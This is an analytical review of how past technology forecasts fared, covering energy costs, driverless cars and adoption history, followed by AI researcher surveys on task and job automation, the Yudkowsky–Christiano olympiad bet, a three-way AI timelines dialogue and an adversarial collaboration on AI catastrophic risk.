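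In 2015 researchers asked wind power specialists to forecast costs, including a low figure they thought the true cost had only a 10% chance of falling below. Between 2014 and 2019 the cost of electricity from onshore wind fell by 28 to 36%, far more than the median expert had expected even in the low-cost case. The researchers repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts, whose cost forecasts for 2050 were about half the earlier ones.

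The specialists had correctly identified larger turbines as the main cause of falling costs, but turbines in the United States grew faster than they expected. They had forecast that typical onshore turbines there would grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 in 2030. By 2019 the average was already 2.5, which is 44% of the expected growth in 31% of the time. Competitive auctions and unusually cheap borrowing also lowered costs, and respondents in the survey had been told to ignore interest rates. The most accurate experts had tended to forecast lower costs and give wider ranges.

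*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' forecasts with those of simple statistical models that extend past cost trends. It checks forecasts made from various past years against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' did. Both approaches were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to the research centre CMCC. The comparison covers at most ten years and six related technologies, so it does not prove that models generally forecast better than experts.

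Forecasts may improve when researchers ask experts about something closer to their own work. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each site needs its own design. They then converted these ratings into a rate at which costs fall as production grows. In a test on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. This fits MacGregor's advice to split a quantity only when people can judge the parts better than the whole.

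Some of the low deployment figures reflect an assumption about policy rather than what forecasters expected to happen. Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* explains that US government baseline projections assume existing policies will continue. Governments instead kept adding support for renewables, yet critics often judge these projections as if they were unconditional forecasts. The policy assumption doesn't explain the errors in the cost forecasts. Some models also underestimated the cost of solar's competitors, according to modellers writing in RenewEconomy.

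The forecasts probably erred in opposite directions because companies build the two technologies differently. Each nuclear plant is a large construction project that depends on regulators and local consent. Factories make solar panels by the million, so producers learn quickly and a buyer can start small. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* argues that small, modular technologies can spread faster because they are less risky and need a smaller investment. Researchers reached this explanation after seeing the results, but a forecaster in 1972 would have needed to know in advance which feature mattered.

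### Driverless cars

Forecasts about self-driving cars show how much the classification of an error depends on the forecast's wording. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully driverless cars in commercial ride services in 2021. It never did, and Argo AI, the company it had backed to develop the technology, closed in 2022. But Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Ford's date was therefore roughly right for when some company could offer such a service, though wrong for Ford.

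Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In the spring of 2025 Waymo, then the largest US operator, had about 1,500 cars and was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. If the task is driving within a mapped district without a human driver, the capability arrived in 2020, and the forecast was wrong about how fast it would spread. If the task is driving wherever a human driver can, the capability had not arrived even by 2025, so the forecast was also wrong about the arrival date.

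### How long adoption has taken

The usual evidence that adoption is slow comes from economic history. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how American factories switched to electricity. Power stations began selling current in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor around the work. Owners of older buildings had little reason to make this change until the buildings wore out.

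If electricity was always going to take over completely, its rise from 5% to 50% in twenty years implies a logistic curve with a steepness of about 0.15 per year. On that curve, going from 12% to 88% takes 27 years, compared with twenty for forecasters A and B. Manufacturing productivity growth picked up only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), measured lags much more widely, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention, though most people there might not use it until much later. The lag was about four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

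Part of this shortening could come from the data, which end in 2003. A technology invented in 1973 cannot show a lag longer than thirty years, and countries that had not adopted it by 2003 are missing from its average. Faster arrival also does not guarantee wider use. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they use new technologies had grown. Anyone who argues that AI will follow the historical pattern therefore has to specify whether they mean the pattern in arrival times or in intensity of use.

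### Did forecasters get capability right?

The table sorts five of the forecasts by their main error.

| Forecast | Outcome | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| 1964: permanent Moon base by 1984 | None built | Ceiling, too high |
| 1964: machine scoring over 150 on an IQ test by 1990 | Machines that could attempt such tests in English came in the 2020s | Timing, at least 30 years too early |
| 1972: 825 to 1,500 GW of US nuclear power by 2000 | About 99 GW | Ceiling, 8 to 15 times too high |
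| Truck batteries at $100 per kWh around 2050 | Reached in 2024 | Timing, about 26 years too late |
| 2019: a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,500 Waymo cars in 2025 | Timing and adoption speed, both too optimistic |

The popular claim that forecasters got capability right and adoption speed wrong does not hold as a general rule. They made large errors about capability in both directions, expecting thinking machines decades too early and cheap batteries decades too late. The claim fits nuclear power and automated shops better, but even there the errors were less about how fast people would adopt the technology than about how much of it they would ever want. Which kind of error a forecast made also depends on when it is scored. If the United States builds hundreds of reactors later this century, the 1972 forecast will look like an error about adoption speed.

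These cases are not a fair sample. People remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or surprisingly right, and forecasters advertise their successes. Kiplinger's *Our Greatest Tech Forecasts of the Last 90 Years*, a publisher's selection from its own newsletter, includes a 1993 forecast of cable television with up to 500 channels in 1995, but it doesn't show how many forecasts failed. Selection may also favor the popular claim, since a working machine that nobody bought makes a better story than one that nobody could build. Albright's exercise is more useful because it scored Kahn and Wiener's complete list, although that list drew attention partly because it was famous. Energy is probably over-represented too, because governments publish detailed statistics on it.

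Systematic checks of past forecasts are rare. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, complain that forecasters seldom look back at their own work. In medicine, *Past speculations of the future* reviewed methods for forecasting new health technologies and found that consulting experts was the main method, and often the only one. It did not examine whether the predictions came true.

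Even careful scoring usually produces one verdict per forecast. Meng and colleagues scored costs without asking how widely people used the technologies, and Albright's judges gave each forecast a single grade. For judges to score the parts of a forecast separately, Kahn and Wiener would have had to give three numbers for automated shops in 1967: the year a shop could run without staff, the share of shops that would eventually do so, and the time the change would take. Judges could then have marked the year right and the share wrong.

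## AI researcher surveys that asked about tasks and about jobs

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016, in nearly identical words. Two of its questions ask when machines will be able to do everything that people do, one in terms of tasks and the other in terms of jobs. In 2023, the combined forecast for jobs was 69 years later than the one for tasks. The wording of the questions and the history of the answers both count against reading this gap as the time society would take to adopt the technology, although 69 years would be a believable length for that.

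### Who answered

AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016. It contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 of them (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The second survey, in the summer of 2022, received 738 replies from researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023 the group widened the pool to six conferences and journals, wrote to about 20,000 people and received 2,778 replies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives the response rate as 15%. The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of how recent forecasts have fared, reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part.

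The survey's response rate was 15%, so its results may be biased. To limit bias, AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each and described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also looked up information about people who had not replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who responded expected machines to match people at every task about 11 years earlier than other respondents did, so a higher response rate would probably have made the forecast date slightly earlier.

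### The same milestone described twice

The tasks question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The jobs question is about "full automation of labor", which is reached when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions include instructions to ignore aspects of the work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

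*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the first three surveys. The table shows the years by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each date is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reached 50%, not the median researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves.

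A few researchers can greatly change the date when the group's average probability reaches 50%. Suppose 45 out of 100 researchers are sure that machines will be able to do every job by 2045, and the other 55 are sure that it will take until 2150. The average stays at 45% from 2045 until 2150, when it passes 50%. If ten of the 55 switched to 2045, the average would pass 50% in 2045.

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the tasks question or the jobs question. In 2023, the tasks question was answered by 1,714 people and the jobs question by 774. The two groups should have held much the same views, so the gap between their answers must come from the questions.

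Under the survey's definitions, the forecasts for tasks and jobs should be almost the same. A job consists of tasks, including deciding what to do next and fitting the pieces together, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do nearly every job.

Reading the 69-year gap as adoption lag means assuming that respondents followed the instruction about feasibility in one question and ignored it in the other. Some may have done so. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) raise that possibility in a preprint of the same paper, drawing on their experience of testing the questions.

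The changes in the gap are harder to explain this way. If the gap measured how long researchers expected adoption to take, they would have raised their estimate by 29 years between 2016 and 2022, then cut it by 35 years in about fifteen months. Nothing about how technology spread in that period would justify such swings. Chance may account for part of them, since only some of the 738 respondents in 2022 saw the jobs question, but in that case the gap is too noisy to measure adoption time.

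### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why researchers gave later dates for jobs than for tasks, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the tasks question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a researcher who fears a war or a ban on AI research has a reason to give a later date for jobs.

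The jobs question also comes at the end of a sequence. Respondents first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable and date that, before dating the automation of all jobs. The sequence resembles the unpacking that Tversky and Koehler studied, because a person who has just thought of the job hardest to automate has a vivid reason to expect a long wait. Many respondents named work like their own. Computer and mathematical occupations were the most common choice, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences with 77. AI Impacts could measure the effect by giving some respondents the jobs question without the earlier ones.

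The blogger thezvi suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents may have expected people to bar AI from at least one job, or someone to go on doing some kind of work. A single exception is enough to fail the "all occupations" condition. A respondent who thought this way would be expressing a view about how far AI will go, but the survey would record it as a late date. This is because Grace and colleagues fitted gamma distributions, which always approach 100% over time and so treat "never" as "very late".

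Respondents who think some job will always stay human probably explain only part of the gap between the two forecasts. The tasks forecast reaches a 10% chance in 2027, and the jobs forecast reaches it in 2037. If the tasks forecast rises evenly between its 10% and 50% dates, it stands at about 30% by 2037. For these respondents alone to lower that 30% to 10%, they would have to make up about two-thirds of the sample, and then the jobs forecast could hardly have reached 50% by 2116.

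The tasks and jobs questions therefore give two dates for nearly the same capability, so they do not separate disagreements about capability from disagreements about adoption. To do that, a survey would have to ask about use directly. For example, it could ask the same people what share of office work AI will be doing ten years after it becomes able to do all of it.

### A year or a probability

The forecast date also depends on whether respondents answer with years or probabilities. AI Impacts gives half of its respondents fixed probabilities and asks for years, as in "by what year is there a 50% chance?" It gives the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asks how likely the milestone is by each.

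In the 2023 survey, respondents who supplied years put the 50% point for the tasks question 17 years away, in about 2040. For those who supplied probabilities, it was 34 years away, in about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers with equal weight. Two surveys that each used only one form of the question could therefore report dates 17 years apart even if their respondents held the same views. This gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between 2022 and 2023.

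The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it is not an accident of one sample. One possible reason is that people who see 50 years among the fixed dates take it as a hint that the milestone could be that far away, and are reluctant to write 95% beside any date. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question gives more accurate answers.

The survey also produced a date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If someone has worked in an area for five years and thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance in that time, the rest will take another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. This is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for every task and far from the 93 years they gave for every job, although each projection concerns only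 one research area.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the tasks and jobs answers and showing the range of responses. Combining them makes sense if both questions are imperfect measures of the same belief about timing, but the result depends on how much weight each question gets. Morgan also prefers showing the range to giving a combined figure. The range was wide. The margin of error around the average forecast shrank in 2023 only because more people answered, not because individual researchers' forecasts had moved closer together.

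AI researchers may not have realised how much their forecasts differed. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when AI could do every task, and 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot".

### The mathematics problem

Nobody will be able to check the 2047 and 2116 forecasts for a long time, and it may be hard even then. Both are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them, and nobody can directly observe that machines could do a job that people are still doing. The survey's narrower questions, about 39 tasks, are easier to check. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, so an AI system doing the task shows that it is feasible.

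In 2023 the combined forecast gave all but six of the tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. The most distant task, reaching even odds in 27 years, was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Yet the same survey gave even odds of machines beating human workers at every task in 24 years, three years sooner. Some respondents may have thought that solving such a problem was beyond what human workers do, but the mismatch is another sign that the dates depend on how a question describes the goal.

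By the December 2024 survey, the median date for the mathematics problem was about 2054, roughly thirty years away, according to Todd. In September 2026, less than two years after that survey, AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, but that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had been too cautious as well, giving a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027.

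Researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think 2026 was possible. In the 2023 forecast for when AI could do every task, the 10% date was a sixth as far away as the 50% date. If the mathematics forecast had the same shape, respondents gave about a 10% chance by the end of 2029 and a smaller one for 2026. Even good forecasts about 39 tasks would include a few surprises of that size, so this miss alone does not prove that researchers were biased towards late dates. Todd's finding that AI experts had underestimated progress on several measures over the previous 18 months adds to the case for bias.

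Answers were more optimistic when the mathematics milestone was described differently. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Assisting is easier than solving, and the panel answered later than the survey respondents, so the difference does not show that either group was better at forecasting.

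The miss is some evidence that the same researchers' other dates are too late, because a person who underestimates progress in mathematics may underestimate it elsewhere. But the survey cannot show how strong this link is. Each respondent in 2023 saw only four of the 39 tasks, so only about one in eleven dated the mathematics problem, and most of those who answered the tasks or jobs question gave no mathematics forecast that could be checked. Progress in mathematics may also carry over poorly to physical work. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve a famous open problem. Solving the problem requires no physical skill, so AI doing it earlier than expected gives little reason to change the forecast for wiring.

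If the result holds, it refutes the view that AI would never solve a famous open problem in mathematics. It does not show how much further AI can go or what share of ordinary work it can do. Forecaster A expected AI to end up doing 90% of office work and Forecaster B expected 30%, but both could have answered 2054 to the mathematics question and been equally wrong.

The miss is not evidence about adoption speed. The survey told respondents to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to attempt the task, and one laboratory can solve a mathematics problem without customers, regulators or retrained staff. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. Those forecasters were not the survey's respondents, but their forecasts covered the same period in which capability forecasts came to look far too slow.

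## Two recorded debates that looked for a bet or a shared crux

The researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys don't question one another. In two written debates, from 2021 and 2023, people who knew each other's arguments well tried to work out why their forecasts differed. The participants in one debate looked for a bet, and those in the other looked for a shared crux.

### Steady growth or a sudden break

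Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In September 2021 they argued in an online chat about Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and they published the log that November (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky had already debated takeoff in 2008 with Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution.

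Christiano also expects a gradual change, and the essay makes the testable claim that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy was growing at 3 to 4%. Christiano reasons that companies invest wherever AI is profitable, so a slightly weaker system that already earns enormous sums should come before any system that could transform the world. Christiano expected trillions of dollars to be going into AI by then. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, further doublings might take a year, then six months, then three. Such a series adds up to two years, so Christiano's takeoff is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's.

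Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5% a year until the world suddenly ends. This view combines a claim about capability with a claim about adoption. Capability can jump because some processes have thresholds. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if the neutron multiplication factor is 0.999 but grows without limit if it is 1.001. Similarly, human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Adoption is slow because regulation holds back much of the economy. Yudkowsky's example was a vaccine that takes a day to design and years to get permission to sell. A laboratory prototype could therefore become dangerous while the economy still looked normal.

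### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky said that systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised people with views like Christiano's. Christiano answered that a view deserves credit only for predictions made in advance, and offered to bet on almost anything.

Christiano and Yudkowsky first considered Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. His forecast was so broad that it was hard to bet against. He also pointed out that competition could keep a company's income far below the value of its product, so income might grow smoothly even if the product's usefulness jumped.

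Christiano then proposed a bet on whether the world economy would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, but agreed that if AI clearly caused it, that would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. However, Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the world ended.

Near the end of the chat, Christiano said he had assumed that anyone who expected a world-ending system to come from nowhere would also expect hugely profitable products to come from nowhere. Yudkowsky did not, because he thought regulation would block the products. This showed that they disagreed about how closely economic impact follows capability, but it also removed most of the questions they could have bet on. Yudkowsky later said the problem was that their near-term forecasts were similar, since both of them extend current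 trends for as long as the trends last. Forecasters A and B had the same difficulty, because their curves almost coincide until about 2030.

### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

They found their bet in the comments below the published chat. At the yearly International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students attempt six hard problems, and about 8% of the students win gold. Yudkowsky suggested that AI might soon make startling progress at proving theorems. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at about 1% by 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The forecast on the platform Metaculus was about 8%.

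Christiano looked up past papers and medal thresholds and raised the gold forecast to 8%, because four complete solutions out of six had been enough for gold in several years. This correction was about how a school contest is scored and not about AI, yet it reduced the ratio between the two forecasts from four to two. Christiano kept the 4% forecast for solving the hardest problem of the year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also dropped a condition that depended on a developer's choice, an existing challenge's requirement that the winning AI be open-source before the contest. Yudkowsky said this kind of obstacle could make a forecast fail even when the capability existed, and Christiano did not care about the requirement either.

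*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms, with credibility rather than money at stake. Yudkowsky would get no credit for a medal below gold, so the bet stayed open when Google DeepMind's systems reached silver standard in 2024. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano later ruled that the AI had to exist before the contest, so a newer model could not win by solving old problems whose answers might be in its training data.

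In July 2025 two companies reported gold-medal scores. OpenAI tested an experimental model in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Luong and Lockhart (2025) then announced Google DeepMind's official result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, as Willison notes in a blog post of the same title. The sixth problem is normally the hardest under Christiano's rule, so neither system did what he had given a 4% chance. The market resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

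### How far the result should move anyone

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. An observer's odds between two models, after seeing a result, are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one model divided by its probability under the other. For a gold medal the ratio is

0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in favour of Yudkowsky.

Had no AI won gold, it would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in favour of Christiano.

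| Belief in Yudkowsky's model beforehand | After gold | If there had been no gold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

Christiano called the factor of two "1 bit of epistemic credit". An observer starting at 50% would need five independent results of this strength, all favoring the same side, to pass 95%.

The bet was a weak test because both men thought gold unlikely. An observer who favoured neither model beforehand would have put the chance of gold at 12%, and the most likely outcome, no gold, would barely have changed anyone's view. Averaged over both outcomes, the bet would have removed only about 1% of that observer's uncertainty about which model was right. One reader of Christiano's post had put the chance of gold at 30%. The gold result favoured that reader's forecast over Yudkowsky's by a factor of 1.9 (30/16), nearly as much as it favoured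 Yudkowsky's over Christiano's.

Even a factor of two is probably too much. Christiano admitted that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable not to update much. Suppose there is an even chance that the two forecasts reflect only a few hours' guessing, in which case both models would give 12%. The probabilities then become 14% and 10%, the ratio falls to 1.4, and the observer who began at 50% ends at 58%.

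The result is also only weak evidence about whether takeoff will be gradual. Christiano's model predicts smooth progress where many well-funded teams compete, and in 2022 few people were investing in theorem proving. An early gold medal is better evidence that powerful AI will come sooner. If AI won gold early, Christiano planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. These updates imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3, so he was ready to treat the medal as slightly stronger evidence about abruptness than about timing. That seems generous to Yudkowsky. AI went from silver standard in 2024 to gold in 2025 while still missing the hardest problem, which looks like the climb through the human range that Christiano had expected, only faster. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written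 just before the 2025 contest, also stressed how high the baseline already was.

### One definition and three dates

*AI Timelines*, published in November 2023, records the second debate, a three-hour written conversation. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, moderated a discussion between Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. All three participants began by forecasting when AI systems could replace 99% of the jobs that people did fully remotely at the time. Their median forecasts were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

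The shared target concerns timing, since it covers what AI could do and leaves out whether employers would use it. Cotra suspected that Kokotajlo generally preferred to forecast a weaker milestone, but that preference could not explain the gap between their dates once they shared a definition. The tenfold difference therefore mostly reflected different views about AI rather than different definitions.

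Erdil's median was long largely because he doubted the method. Cotra and Kokotajlo both used models that estimate how much computing power advanced AI needs and when developers will have it. Erdil thought there was a 50% chance that such a model captured most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra; otherwise, he saw no other clear path to advanced AI and expected a much longer wait. Overall, he gave a one-in-three chance that advanced AI would take more than 75 years.

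For a few years, developers could train much larger systems simply by spending more. After that, they would need new chip factories and data centres, and progress would slow. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI would meet the target before then, and Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Cotra also thought Kokotajlo left too little room for things taking longer than expected. Kokotajlo replied that such delays affect plans made up of imagined steps, and that nobody halves the slope of a long-running trend to allow for them. Cotra remarked that the difference between 25% and 50% was about one bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about.

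### From dates to transfer

The conversation became more productive when it reached transfer, the ability to apply skills learned on some tasks to very different ones. Human brains, for example, evolved for hunting and gathering, but people now use them to run companies. Cotra and Erdil both doubted that AI would soon generalise so widely. This was one of Erdil's main reasons for expecting AI to fall short of replacing most workers. He expected the systems of the early 2030s to be excellent at some things and to have bizarre gaps elsewhere.

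The group described an observation that would test this. Developers would train a system on several kinds of video game and then show it a kind it had never seen, such as a first-person shooter. Erdil said he would move substantially towards Cotra's view if, by 2025, the system could play the new game decently after about an hour of practice. Cotra would also have shortened her forecast.

Transfer was not a double crux in Sabien's sense, because Kokotajlo's forecast did not depend on it. He expected developers to train systems directly on programming and AI research, and he expected those systems to then speed up everything else. Cotra agreed that this could work, comparing such systems to grizzly bears born with an instinct for catching salmon, but she expected the missing general ability to cause many small delays. Cotra and Erdil therefore made similar forecasts about transfer but disagreed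 about how much its absence would matter.

Kokotajlo also wrote a six-step scenario, and each participant said how likely "AGI by 2027" would seem after each step. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

| After this step | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
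| 2. Mid-2024: it becomes a popular assistant that works on tasks alone | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a larger model plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: millions use it like a colleague, and AI researchers say it doubles their output | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: it does nearly all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

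These conditional forecasts show where the disagreement lies more precisely than the medians do. Between steps 4 and 5, Erdil's odds rise about 44-fold, while Kokotajlo's and Cotra's roughly double. Erdil could accept that millions of people treated an AI as a colleague and still think AGI by 2027 unlikely.

Part of that jump came from wording. Erdil had taken step 5 to mean an AI that could run nearly the whole laboratory. He said that if it did only the research and could not take over the other work, he might raise his 30% only slightly or not at all. Unlike the question about remote jobs, the scenario never defined AGI, so the dispute over wording returned. Mid-2026 passed without the sixth step, but that is little evidence about Kokotajlo's forecast, because he had written the scenario as a thought experiment and his median was a year later.

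### What they said afterwards

In early 2025 all three gave updated views in comments below the dialogue. Cotra's forecast had become much shorter, close to that of another commenter whose view was about halfway between her original one and Kokotajlo's. On a ratio scale, the midpoint between 13 years and 4 years is about 7 years. Cotra had funded tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected agents to master these tasks in two to three years, but they were on course to do so in one to one and a half.

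Cotra's doubts had shifted from whether AI skills transfer between kinds of task to whether benchmark gains transfer to ordinary use. She had expected a reliable assistant that could book flights and restaurants before agents could do programming tasks lasting more than an hour, but the programming came first. If she had seen both the assistant and the faster benchmark progress, her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's. The missing assistant hardly changed Kokotajlo's view, because he had predicted in 2021 that useful ones would appear only a year or two before superintelligence. Later in 2025, Cotra discussed transfer to ordinary use with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, asking whether AI agents must fail in real conditions before they can improve and whether people will agree to be the test subjects.

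Kokotajlo's median was still 2027. Agents had improved faster than he expected in 2024, and large new models had arrived more slowly. He later led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began.

Erdil shortened his median from 40 years to 30. In the dialogue he had guessed that AI might win gold at the math olympiad within five years and that single AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year within ten. AI won gold after twenty months. In early 2025 a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had taken in $4 billion in 2024 and would reach about $30 billion in 2026, three years after the dialogue, if its revenue kept tripling each year. Erdil agreed that mathematics and revenue were ahead of his expectations. He changed his median by only ten years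 because he thought progress in acting independently and staying coherent over long tasks mattered more, and that progress was still roughly on trend.

The distance between the outer medians shrank from 36 years (2027 and 2063) to 28 (2027 and 2055). The ratio between the times remaining grew to more than ten, because Kokotajlo's date was now about two years away and Erdil's was thirty. Cotra moved much closer to Kokotajlo, but she attributed this to the test results rather than anything said in the dialogue. When the three gave their revised views, none of them cited the video game test, the one observation that Erdil had said in advance would change his mind.

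The scenario's first row contained a much better bet than the olympiad. Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance and Erdil gave it 6%. If AGI arrived by then, the likelihood ratio would be about 8 in Kokotajlo's favour, and if it did not, about 1.9 in Erdil's. On average, learning the outcome would remove about 19% of a neutral observer's uncertainty between the two, roughly 17 times as much as the olympiad bet. To make the bet usable, they would have had to replace "AGI" with the definition they had already agreed on, 99% of remote jobs, and give their probabilities again.

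## An adversarial collaboration on catastrophic risk from AI

Earlier in 2023, before Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil's three-hour conversation, 22 people spent eight weeks on a more organised attempt to explain a larger disagreement, about whether AI will cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods and was co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design the questions or tests meant to separate their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal Risk Analysis, gives a shorter account.

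The Institute had already held a forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much. Their views of the near future were often similar, so the near-term questions did little to explain the gap. Experts expected AI to win gold at the mathematical olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, and both dates were too late. The researchers had written the near-term questions themselves, and in the new project they asked the participants to look for better ones.

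### Recruiting people who disagree

The eleven sceptics were tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and whose reasoning had impressed the researchers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the researchers expected each of them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended the first candidates. The size of the gap between the groups therefore reflects how the researchers chose them, not opinion among experts in general.

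All 22 participants answered the same "ultimate question", whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics also had more to study, because the researchers asked them to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The sceptics therefore had more opportunity to be persuaded than the concerned group.

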